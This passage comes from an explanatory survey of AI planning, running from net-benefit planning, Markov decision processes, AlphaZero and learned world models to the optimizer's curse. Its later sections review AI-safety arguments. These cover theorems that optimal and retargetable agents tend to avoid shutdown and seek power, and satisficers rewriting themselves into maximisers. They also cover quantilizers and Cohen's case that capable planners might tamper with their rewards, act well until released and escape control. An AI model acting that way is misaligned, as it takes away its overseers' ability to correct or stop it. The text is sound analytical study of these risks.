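All these tracks assume that a plan must achieve the whole goal. But the 2002 organisers had already included satellite problems with very few stated goals, where a plan's score depended on how much data the satellites recorded. A planner that looked only for a valid plan could meet the stated goals and record very little data.

The 2006 competition, whose results Gerevini (2006) presented in *5th International Planning Competition*, introduced PDDL3, a new version of the planning language. PDDL3 lets users state *preferences*, which are conditions that a plan should meet but may violate at a stated penalty. A preference can concern the final state or what happens while the plan is carried out. For example, a delivery company might prefer a parcel to arrive by noon and set a penalty for lateness.

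Preferences are useful when a planner lacks the resources to achieve all its goals, which researchers call *oversubscription*. *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) gives the example of a Mars rover that should carry out experiments in many places but has limited battery power. If each goal has a reward, the planner can look for the plan with the highest *net benefit*, the total reward for the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions.

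Suppose a rover can collect a soil sample, worth 10, and take a photograph, worth 6. Done separately, the sample costs 7 and the photograph costs 8. Doing both costs only 11, because the two places are close together and the rover makes most of the journey only once.

| Goals achieved | Reward | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soil sample | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Photograph | 6 | 8 | −2 |
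| Both | 16 | 11 | 5 |

The photograph is not worth a separate trip, but if the rover is already collecting the sample, the photograph adds 6 to the reward and only 4 to the cost, so the best plan does both. If doing both cost 14, the net benefit would be 2, and the rover should collect only the sample. The planner therefore cannot choose the goals before planning, because the best choice depends on the cost of each combination of goals.

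If every goal is optional, an empty plan is valid, so searching for just any valid plan is pointless. The user has to ask for the best plan or set a minimum net benefit.

The same problem can be written with penalties instead of rewards. The penalty is 10 for not collecting the sample and 6 for not taking the photograph, and the planner minimises the cost of the actions plus the penalties. The totals are 16 for doing nothing, 13 for collecting only the sample, 18 for taking only the photograph and 11 for doing both. Each total is 16 minus the net benefit, so the plans rank in the same order.

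Quality ratios, however, depend on which of the two equivalent descriptions is used. By net benefit, the plan that collects only the sample scores 3/5, or 0.6, and doing nothing scores zero. By total cost, collecting only the sample scores 11/13, or about 0.85, and doing nothing scores 11/16, or about 0.69. The choice of description doesn't change which plans are optimal, but it can give a useless plan a fairly good ratio.

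Rewards can also depend on each other. Benton points out that one shoe is worth nothing without the other. A second car is worth less than the first, and a hotel reservation in Hawaii is useful only to someone who has a ticket there. Suppose each shoe costs 5 and a pair is worth 30. Buying one shoe has a net benefit of −5, and buying both has one of 20. A planner that added one goal at a time, and only when it raised the net benefit, would never buy the first shoe.

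With n optional goals there are 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a million for twenty goals. One entrant in the 2008 net-benefit track, HSP\*P, looked for an optimal plan for each combination, always continuing with the combination that seemed most promising. It solved 49 of 180 problems, while the winner, Gamer, solved 71. HSP\*P solved the most crew-scheduling problems of the three entrants, 16 to Gamer's 4, but it solved none of the puzzles based on peg solitaire, while Gamer solved 24.

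The organisers had also planned a satisficing version of this track, with the same objective but no requirement to find the optimum. Eleven teams registered for it, but only one submitted a planner, so the organisers cancelled it.

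## Since the 1990s: planning with uncertain outcomes and learned models

The competition tracks described so far assumed that every action has exactly one outcome. A real rover's wheels may slip, and a fixed sequence of actions can then fail through bad luck. The planner needs a policy instead, with an action ready for every state. During the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence took up the standard model for such problems, the *Markov decision process*, from operations research. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, define it by five things:

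- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that doing a in s leads to s′
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the average reward for doing a in s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

The *value* of a policy π in state s is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from there:

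V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and dynamic programming can find one if there are few enough states.

For example, a machine is either working or broken. At full speed it earns 14 a day, but half the time it breaks by evening, and the next day goes on repairs and earns nothing. At low speed it earns 12 a day and never breaks. Let γ be 0.8. Low speed is worth 12 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.8² × 12 + …, which comes to 60. If W is the value of the full-speed policy with a working machine, its value with a broken one is 0.8W, so

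W = 14 + 0.8 × (0.5W + 0.5 × 0.8W) = 14 + 0.72W,

and W is 50. The *value loss* of a policy is the optimal policy's value minus its own.

| Policy | Value when working | Value when broken | Value loss when working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Full speed | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Never run the machine | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In classical planning, a sequence of actions either reaches the goal or fails. Here the objective is a quantity, and every policy, even doing nothing, achieves some amount of it. An owner who wants a policy that merely works has to say how much is enough. Full speed, for example, is satisfactory if the standard is 45 but not if it is 55. A user can still state a goal by giving a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. Even then, success is a matter of degree, because without discounting the value of a policy is its probability of reaching the goal.

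### Planning as improving a policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, use "planning" for any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, whether or not the result is optimal. Suppose the owner starts with the full-speed policy, worth 50. The planner calculates that running the machine slowly today and at full speed from tomorrow is worth 12 + 0.8 × 50 = 52, so it switches to low speed. In this example, that one change produces the optimal policy. In a larger problem, the planner may run out of time after improving the policy in only a few states, but the computation still counts as planning.

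DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, plans this way by *tree search*. Before each move it runs hundreds or thousands of simulations from the current position. In each one it follows a line of play, choosing at every position the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, and P(a) is the probability that a neural network gave the move before any search. N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A ten times, with an average result of 0.50, and move B twice, with an average of 0.45. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.91. The search tries B next because B scores higher, having been tried fewer times.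 When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the search uses this estimate to update the averages along the line of play. In competitive play, AlphaZero makes the move it has tried most often.

During training, AlphaZero adjusts its network to match the moves its search explored most, so later searches start from better guesses. The search improves on the network's choice but doesn't prove that the resulting move is best. A\* can rule out paths it has not explored because an admissible heuristic never makes a path look longer than it is. AlphaZero's network can overrate or underrate a move, so one that the search neglected may have been better.

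AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its model, so it predicts exactly how each move changes the board. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learns its model from experience. The model predicts only what the search needs: rewards, likely moves and the value of the positions they lead to. It does not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

### Why a shorter horizon can do better

A policy that is optimal in a learned model can be worse than another policy in the real world. Suppose a second machine breaks on only one full-speed day in ten. Full speed is worth about 65 and is the better policy. The owner, who does not know the breakdown rate, runs the machine at full speed for two days and sees one breakdown. In a model built from those two days, the chance of a breakdown is one half and the optimal policy is to run slowly, which is actually worth about 5 less than full speed.

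A planner with a discount factor of 0.1 would avoid this mistake because it gives tomorrow so little weight that it picks full speed whatever the breakdown rate. But on the first machine, which does break half the time, it would make the wrong choice and lose 10.

Jiang and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. If the planner knows the rewards, lowering the discount factor reduces the number of policies that any set of transition probabilities could make optimal. At zero there is only one, barring ties, which is to take the highest immediate reward. Near 1, for a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal, so accidents in the data have many more ways to mislead the planner. Let γ₀ be the discount factor that the user cares about, γ the one the planner uses, and n the number of times the data show each action in each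 state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value loss in any state is at most

(γ₀ − γ)Rmax / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n),

where rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the price of looking less far ahead than the user wants. The second is the price of trusting the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

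To test this, they generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and two actions each. For each process they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. They fitted a model to every data set, computed the model's optimal policy under eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured each policy's reward in the true process with a discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Planners often treat a discount factor γ as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. By that rule, the true horizon was 100 steps, but the best policies came from planning two or three steps ahead.

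The pattern also appeared in tree search with an accurate model, where the error came from sampling too few possible futures. In RockSample, a test problem about a rover looking for valuable rocks, the program sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs from its current state. An intermediate search depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. The best horizon depends on the amount of data, and Jiang and colleagues found that they could choose it by checking policies against data held back from the model. Choosing it this way did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at each data size.

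### The optimiser's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose ten plans are each worth exactly 100, and a model estimates their values with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 115. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, in which the average excess is 0.56 standard deviations for two plans, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For a thousand plans it is about 3.2, so the highest estimate would average about 132.

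To prove this, let the chosen plan have estimated value E and true value V, and let the truly best plan have estimated value E′ and true value V′.

1. The planner chose the highest estimate, so E ≥ E′.
2. No plan is better than the best one, so V ≤ V′.
3. Therefore E − V ≥ E′ − V′.
4. The error E′ − V′ averages zero, because which plan is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The error in the chosen plan's estimate therefore averages zero or more.

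With ten equal plans, the planner expects 115 and gets 100, a disappointment of 15, but it loses no value because no other choice would have earned more. When the plans differ, it can also lose value by choosing a worse plan. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that a mistake in their simulation had made the original disappointment figures for unequal plans too low. For three plans worth 90, 100 and 110, with the same errors as before, the corrected disappointment averages 5.4 instead of 2.2. The planner picks the best plan 73 percent of the time and otherwise loses 10 or 20, so its average value loss is between 2.7 and 5.4.

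Accepting the first satisfactory plan does not remove the problem. If every plan is worth 100 and the planner accepts the first one estimated at 100 or more, the accepted estimate averages 108. If the standard is 115, the planner has to evaluate about fifteen plans on average, and the accepted estimate averages 119. A planner with a high standard can therefore overestimate its chosen plan by more than one that picks the best of ten.

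Smith and Winkler recommended combining each estimate with what the planner would have expected beforehand. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the model's error has the same standard deviation, an estimate of 115 should shrink halfway towards 100, to 107.5. If another plan has an estimate of 130 but the standard deviation of its error is 20, only a fifth of the excess over 100 should remain, which gives 106 and makes the first plan the better choice despite its lower estimate.

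Ben-Haim objects that a planner may not know these probabilities. He instead sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan whose estimate can be wrong by the most, relative to its likely error, before the value falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 95, the plan estimated at 115 has a margin of 20/10 = 2 and the plan estimated at 130 has a margin of 35/20 = 1.75, so the first is safer. With a minimum of 110, the margins are 0.5 and 1, so the second is safer.

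If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every plan, comparing more plans of the same kind makes the planner more overconfident but does not make its choice worse on average. If some plans have larger errors, comparing more plans can lead to a worse choice. Suppose ten ordinary plans are each worth 100, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Ten unusual plans are each worth 80, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30 because the model was trained on few plans like them. On average, the highest estimate is about 115 among the ordinary plans and about 126 among the unusual ones. A planner that compares all twenty will therefore usually pick an unusual plan, worth 20 less than what it would have picked from the ordinary plans alone.

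### Searching in learned world models

Robotics researchers now run such searches inside *world models*, neural networks that predict what will follow an action, often from camera images. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws 300 random sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the sequences that are predicted to end closest to a picture of the goal, draws 300 new ones around them, and repeats this up to 30 times. It then carries out the average of the best sequences.

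The search minimises a predicted distance, but researchers usually report how often the plan works when a simulator executes it. In Push-T, for instance, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into place. An attempt succeeds if both end near their target positions and the block is within 20 degrees of its target angle. Like coverage, a success rate doesn't reflect how close a failed attempt came or how roundabout a successful one was.

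It also measures the model and the planner together. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three published models and their search budgets fixed and changed only how the planner draws actions. Two of the models, DINO-WM and DDP-WM, take actions in blocks of five. The standard planner draws all five independently, so the actions tend to cancel out and the search seldom tries a large movement. Drawing one action per block and repeating it cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. This suggests that the search caused at least an estimated 55 percent of the original failures, though sampling uncertainty means that this minimum could be as low as 38 percent.

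A failure can also come from the model's ranking of the plans. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated the two causes by giving the model a sequence of actions already known to work. If the model scores that sequence better than everything the planner tried, the search missed a good plan; otherwise, the model overrated a bad one. On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, where a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening doors, all 67 of its failures were scoring failures. The model predicted a distance to the goal of 0.58 for the known solutions, whose true distance was zero, and 0.32 for the plans it preferred. The same distance ranked a successful plan above a failed one for the same task 98 percent of the time when calculated from actual outcomes, but only 25 percent of the time when calculated from the model's predictions.

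They then made the search four times larger.

| Task and model | Successes, normal search | Successes, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted distance on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the true distances did not fall with them. The improvement in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Extra optimisation helps when the model ranks good plans above bad ones and the search has not yet found the good ones. If the model's errors vary more between plans than the true results do, extra optimisation instead selects plans that the model rates too highly.

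Whether scoring causes most of the failures on a task can depend on the model. Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's numbers at progressively lower precision while keeping the Push-T task and the planner the same. Scoring failures rose from 22 percent of all failures at full precision to 91 percent at four bits.

Longer searches can turn a working plan into a failing one. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), success on Wall, a task where an agent has to get through a door, peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but did not solve the problem, because ordinary actions can still form a sequence that the model mispredicts. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a similar divergence in a planner that repeatedly adjusts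 its actions to lower the predicted cost. The predicted cost is the true cost plus the model's error, so an adjustment can lower it by improving the plan or by making the prediction more optimistic.

Results also depend on how the planner uses its candidates. Yin and colleagues gave their repeated actions to a planner that executes the single best-scoring sequence instead of an average. Its successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 of 96. In a sample of 24 tasks, 35 percent of its movements were outside the training range, compared with less than 1 percent for the averaging planner. The model predicted a typical cost of 0.13 for its plans, but the actual cost was 0.54.

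On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues got better results by averaging recorded action sequences than by having a model choose among them. They took 30 sequences with similar starting and final hand positions and executed their average, which solved 127 of 168 new tasks. When a model chose among the same 30 sequences, it solved at most 87. The averaging method relied on information about where the hand should end up, and it solved only 13 tasks without it.

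A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a planner can use it. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested models of a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The models also had to predict irrelevant details, such as a wandering object. Two models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but the planner succeeded 97 percent of the time with the one whose errors mostly concerned irrelevant details, and 37 percent with the one that mispredicted things like the positions of the agent and the key. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant details.

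A planner can also limit the damage by acting on part of its plan, observing the result and planning again. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares this with a single larger search. In PointMaze, a navigation task, replanning succeeded 89.6 percent of the time after scoring 1,920 sequences per attempt, while one plan chosen from 9,000 succeeded 77.1 percent of the time. On Push-T, the single large search succeeded 67.4 percent of the time and replanning 36.1 percent. The single search still did better when both methods scored the same number of sequences, solving 70 of 144 attempts while replanning solved 52.

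## Since the 2010s: which arguments about dangerous planners need optimality

A plan can also do harm when the planner has predicted its results correctly. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky gave the example of an agent that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment in order to prove a mathematical conjecture. Critics replied that such fears project human instincts onto machines.

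The first proof of a general tendency of this kind was about optimal policies. Most working planners do not guarantee an optimal plan, so if the argument depended on optimality, it would have little bearing on them.

### A theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that follow optimal policies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its reward depends only on that state. In the main theorem, the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time.

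For example, a robot at Start can go to Off, where it shuts down for good, or to a hall. From the hall it can go to the lab or the yard, and it can then stay there indefinitely or cross to the other. In the long run only the place where it settles matters, so the robot should settle wherever the reward is highest. Suppose the rewards for Off, the lab and the yard are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and the lab or the yard has it in the other four.

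The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes Off the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of Off and the lab gives a function that makes the lab best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour the rooms as favour Off. Turner and colleagues proved this for any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger contains a copy of the smaller and the outcomes do not overlap. They conjectured that if one direction leads to 500 times as many outcomes, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved this.

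To say that such a policy seeks power, they needed a measure of power. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions,

where V\*(s) is the value of an optimal policy from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s and γ is the discount factor. The subtraction removes the reward for the starting position, which the agent did not choose, and the factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the hall is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

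"Tend" in the paper's title refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, each weighted equally, not to the probability that a designer will choose one that favours the rooms. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. A designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown could give Off the highest reward, and the optimal policy would then take the robot there.

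The same count applies to the lab, since most reward functions make it best to settle somewhere else. Off differs from the lab because the robot cannot leave it. The robot can pass through the lab on the way to the yard, but it must avoid Off entirely to end up anywhere else. The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. With a discount factor of zero, it compares only the rewards of Off and the hall, and each is higher in half of the arrangements.

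Gaining power is also not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks do not let an agent observe everything. An example in their appendix shows why the lack of optimality could matter. A path to the left leads to two endings, each reached by half of the available actions. A path to the right leads to three endings, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the left because it will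 almost certainly never find the two rare actions.

A second difficulty is that training a system with rewards does not ensure that it pursues reward. Training uses the rewards to adjust a neural network's weights, and the resulting policy may not seek reward in new situations.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* towards a larger set of outcomes if rearranging any setting that favours the smaller set can make it favour the larger one. If each such setting has n rearrangements of this kind, and no two settings share one, then counting them is enough to show that at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

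The robot's six reward functions illustrate this for three ways of choosing. The satisficer picks at random among places with a reward of at least 3.

| Rewards for Off, lab, yard | Maximiser's choice | Minimiser's choice | Satisficer's chance of choosing Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Off | yard | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Off | lab | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | lab | yard | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | yard | lab | 1/2 |
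| 0, 10, 5 | lab | Off | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | yard | Off | 0 |

The satisficer is never more likely to choose Off than a room, and in two rows it is certain to choose a room. Averaged over the rows, all three choosers end up in Off a third of the time. A robot that ignored the rewards and picked a place at random would do the same. The tendency to avoid Off therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and it can appear without optimisation.

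Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for several other choosers. One draws a fixed number of options at random and takes the best of them, and another chooses better options with higher probability. More generally, the theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. It does not cover a robot that always goes to Off, because changing the reward does not change what that robot does.

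It also fails for a system that cannot reach the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not send it anywhere else. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, but stays in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room. Swapping the two rewards would send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want systems that can do many different tasks.

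Ordinary planners fit this description well, since a user can change the goal in the problem file without changing the rest of the program. If the goal is to be in the lab, every valid plan avoids Off, so a planner that returns any valid plan will avoid shutdown as reliably as one that returns the shortest. The argument requires the planner to be competent enough to find a working plan, but the plan doesn't have to be optimal.

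The new theorem has the same weakness as the old one when used to predict how a particular system will behave, because it still counts settings that people might never choose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking systems. They add that power-seeking is no cause for concern if the system's aims match human interests, as when a mapping robot protects itself from being switched off.

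### A threshold does not rule out extreme plans

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, disputed the idea that Simon's satisficer is safer than a maximiser because it stops once a plan is good enough. His short post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips and is content once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten.

The threshold sets a minimum for what a plan must achieve, but no maximum. Buying a box of ten paperclips that has a 90 percent chance of arriving meets it, and so does seizing a factory and making millions. If the agent picks at random among satisfactory plans, and most of these are extreme, it will probably pick an extreme one. If it takes the first satisfactory plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches, so two planners with the same threshold can differ greatly in how safe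 they are.

Armstrong's own argument concerns an agent that can rewrite itself and only needs to reach a threshold of expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility achieves at least as much of it as one that sometimes settles for less, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore one way for the agent to reach its threshold, and it may be the easiest way if rewriting itself is simple and the original task is complicated.

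A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the threshold.

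The example assumes that Sally judges each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she could refuse the first prize and would not need to rewrite herself, but she would then be acting as a maximiser would in this game. If remaining a satisficer already meets the threshold, the agent has no reason to change. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, which is less than the title claims. How often it would happen depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable plans, which the definition does not specify.

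Another reply is to cap the number of paperclips instead of the expected number. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that values no paperclips beyond the ninth would reject it and make nine. But this agent still maximises a capped quantity, so it prefers a 99.9 percent chance of nine paperclips to a 99 percent chance. Armstrong notes that it might obsessively count the ones it has.

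### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule for picking among good plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people would make for the same task. It ranks them by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth.

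Let p(x) be the probability of plan x in the trusted distribution, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Plans in the best fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make their probabilities add up to 1:

Q(x) = p(x)/q for plans in the best fraction, and Q(x) = 0 for all others.

A plan on the boundary counts only in part. In every case Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q. Now let h(x) be the expected harm from plan x, which is never negative. Then

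expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x)h(x).

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as high.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely plans and exactly one causes a disaster, so a plan drawn from the whole distribution has a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the best 100 plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, the risk is 1 in 100, and otherwise it is zero. A maximiser would be certain to choose the disastrous plan if it ranked first. Lowering q raises the average measured utility of the chosen plan but loosens the bound on the risk. At q = 0.0001, the quantilizer always takes the top plan and the bound is 1, which offers no protection.

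The bound holds even if the utility function is inaccurate. Even if it ranks the most harmful plans first, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The bound also limits the probability of creating a maximiser. If plans drawn from the trusted distribution delegate to a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

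MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. To satisfy the bound for every possible kind of harm, a chooser cannot give any plan x a probability above p(x)/q. It then gets the highest expected utility by giving as much probability as the limit allows to the top-ranked plans first, which is what a quantilizer does. A quantilizer is therefore an optimiser under a constraint, although it does not look for the single best plan.

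A satisficer can have the same guarantee if it draws plans from the trusted distribution until one meets its threshold. Its q is then the share of trusted plans that meet the threshold. If one in 100 does, the risk in the example is again at most 1 in 100. If only one in a million does, the formula gives a limit of 100, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the threshold can therefore remove the guarantee, even if the program is otherwise unchanged.

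Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem covers quantilizers only if the trusted distribution gives every outcome the same probability. For the robot with three places to end up, such a quantilizer with q = 1/3 behaves exactly like a maximiser, so random sampling alone does not make the robot accept shutdown. Suppose instead that the trusted operators would send the robot to Off 98 percent of the time and to each room 1 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then avoids shutdown with probability at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, whatever the rewards.

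The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The trusted plans are as safe as they seem.** A person might abandon a plan when something goes wrong. A machine that carries out the same list of steps without stopping could cause harm that the person would have prevented.
- **Harm is never negative.** Suppose half of the trusted plans cause one unit of harm and the other half prevent one unit. The average is zero, but if the harmful half ranks higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always causes one unit.
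- **The quantilizer makes a single choice.** Suppose a disaster requires an unusual action on two separate occasions, and trusted people take each one independently with a probability of 1 in 100. Their risk is 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh each time could take both unusual actions with certainty.

The last problem goes away if the quantilizer chooses one complete plan at the start, but it then needs a trusted distribution of complete plans and cannot adapt the plan by quantilizing again. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where the usual actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

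### Regulating long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Its definition, as read out on a Center for AI Policy podcast, covers algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

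The definition does not require optimality. A program that compares ten plans and takes the one it predicts will work best would qualify, even if a better plan exists or its predictions are wrong. It is less clear whether satisficers and quantilizers qualify. A satisficer ranks plans that reach its threshold above plans that do not, but ranks all the plans that reach it equally. A quantilizer ranks all its plans but, by design, ignores part of the ranking when it chooses. A regulator would have to decide whether "prefer" refers to how a program ranks plans or to which plan it chooses.

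Cohen's case for expecting danger relies more on strong optimisation. In the podcast, he argued that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that fully maximising it requires removing anything that might interfere. A fuller version of his argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and acts rationally under uncertainty. The agent must also consider that tampering with the source of its rewards might be worthwhile, be able to test this without giving up much, and have some way of taking control. These assumptions require a very competent agent, but not an exactly optimal policy.

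Cohen has also designed an agent that could be optimal without having this incentive. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and its objective counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward. The design is safe because of this short horizon. The proposed law likewise depends on an agent's horizon as well as its capability.

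Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but they are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. A test that gives a capable agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake chance can behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore want to restrict such agents before anyone builds them, and to control the resources needed to make them.

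Regulators would need a way to measure which agents are capable enough. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, observes that the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act also uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Osogami objects that much of an agent's planning ability can come from computation after training, such as tree search. That computation is also hard to measure, because agents can store results for later use or run many searches in parallel. Running more copies of a random search raises the chance that one finds the best solution, but also the chance that one finds a harmful loophole.

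Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators allow sequences of T. Regulators don't have to assume anything about whether the agent is optimal, or measure the state of the world. The rule does assume that each action is harmless by itself in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones.

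The number of actions depends on how the designer divides up the task. The same block move took two actions in one version of Blocksworld and one in another. A developer could similarly stay within the limit by combining a long procedure into a single action. The limit would also apply equally to a thousand routine steps and a thousand steps of a carefully chosen strategy, though Osogami is mainly concerned about long sequences of optimised actions.

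## Since 2022: planning as producing steps that work

If someone asks a large language model (a program trained to predict text) how to make breakfast, it will write a list of steps. The list looks like a plan, but nobody has formally defined the goal or specified which actions are possible. In 2022 two groups of researchers developed ways to score such lists by whether the steps worked. Neither gave credit for plans that were shorter or used fewer resources.

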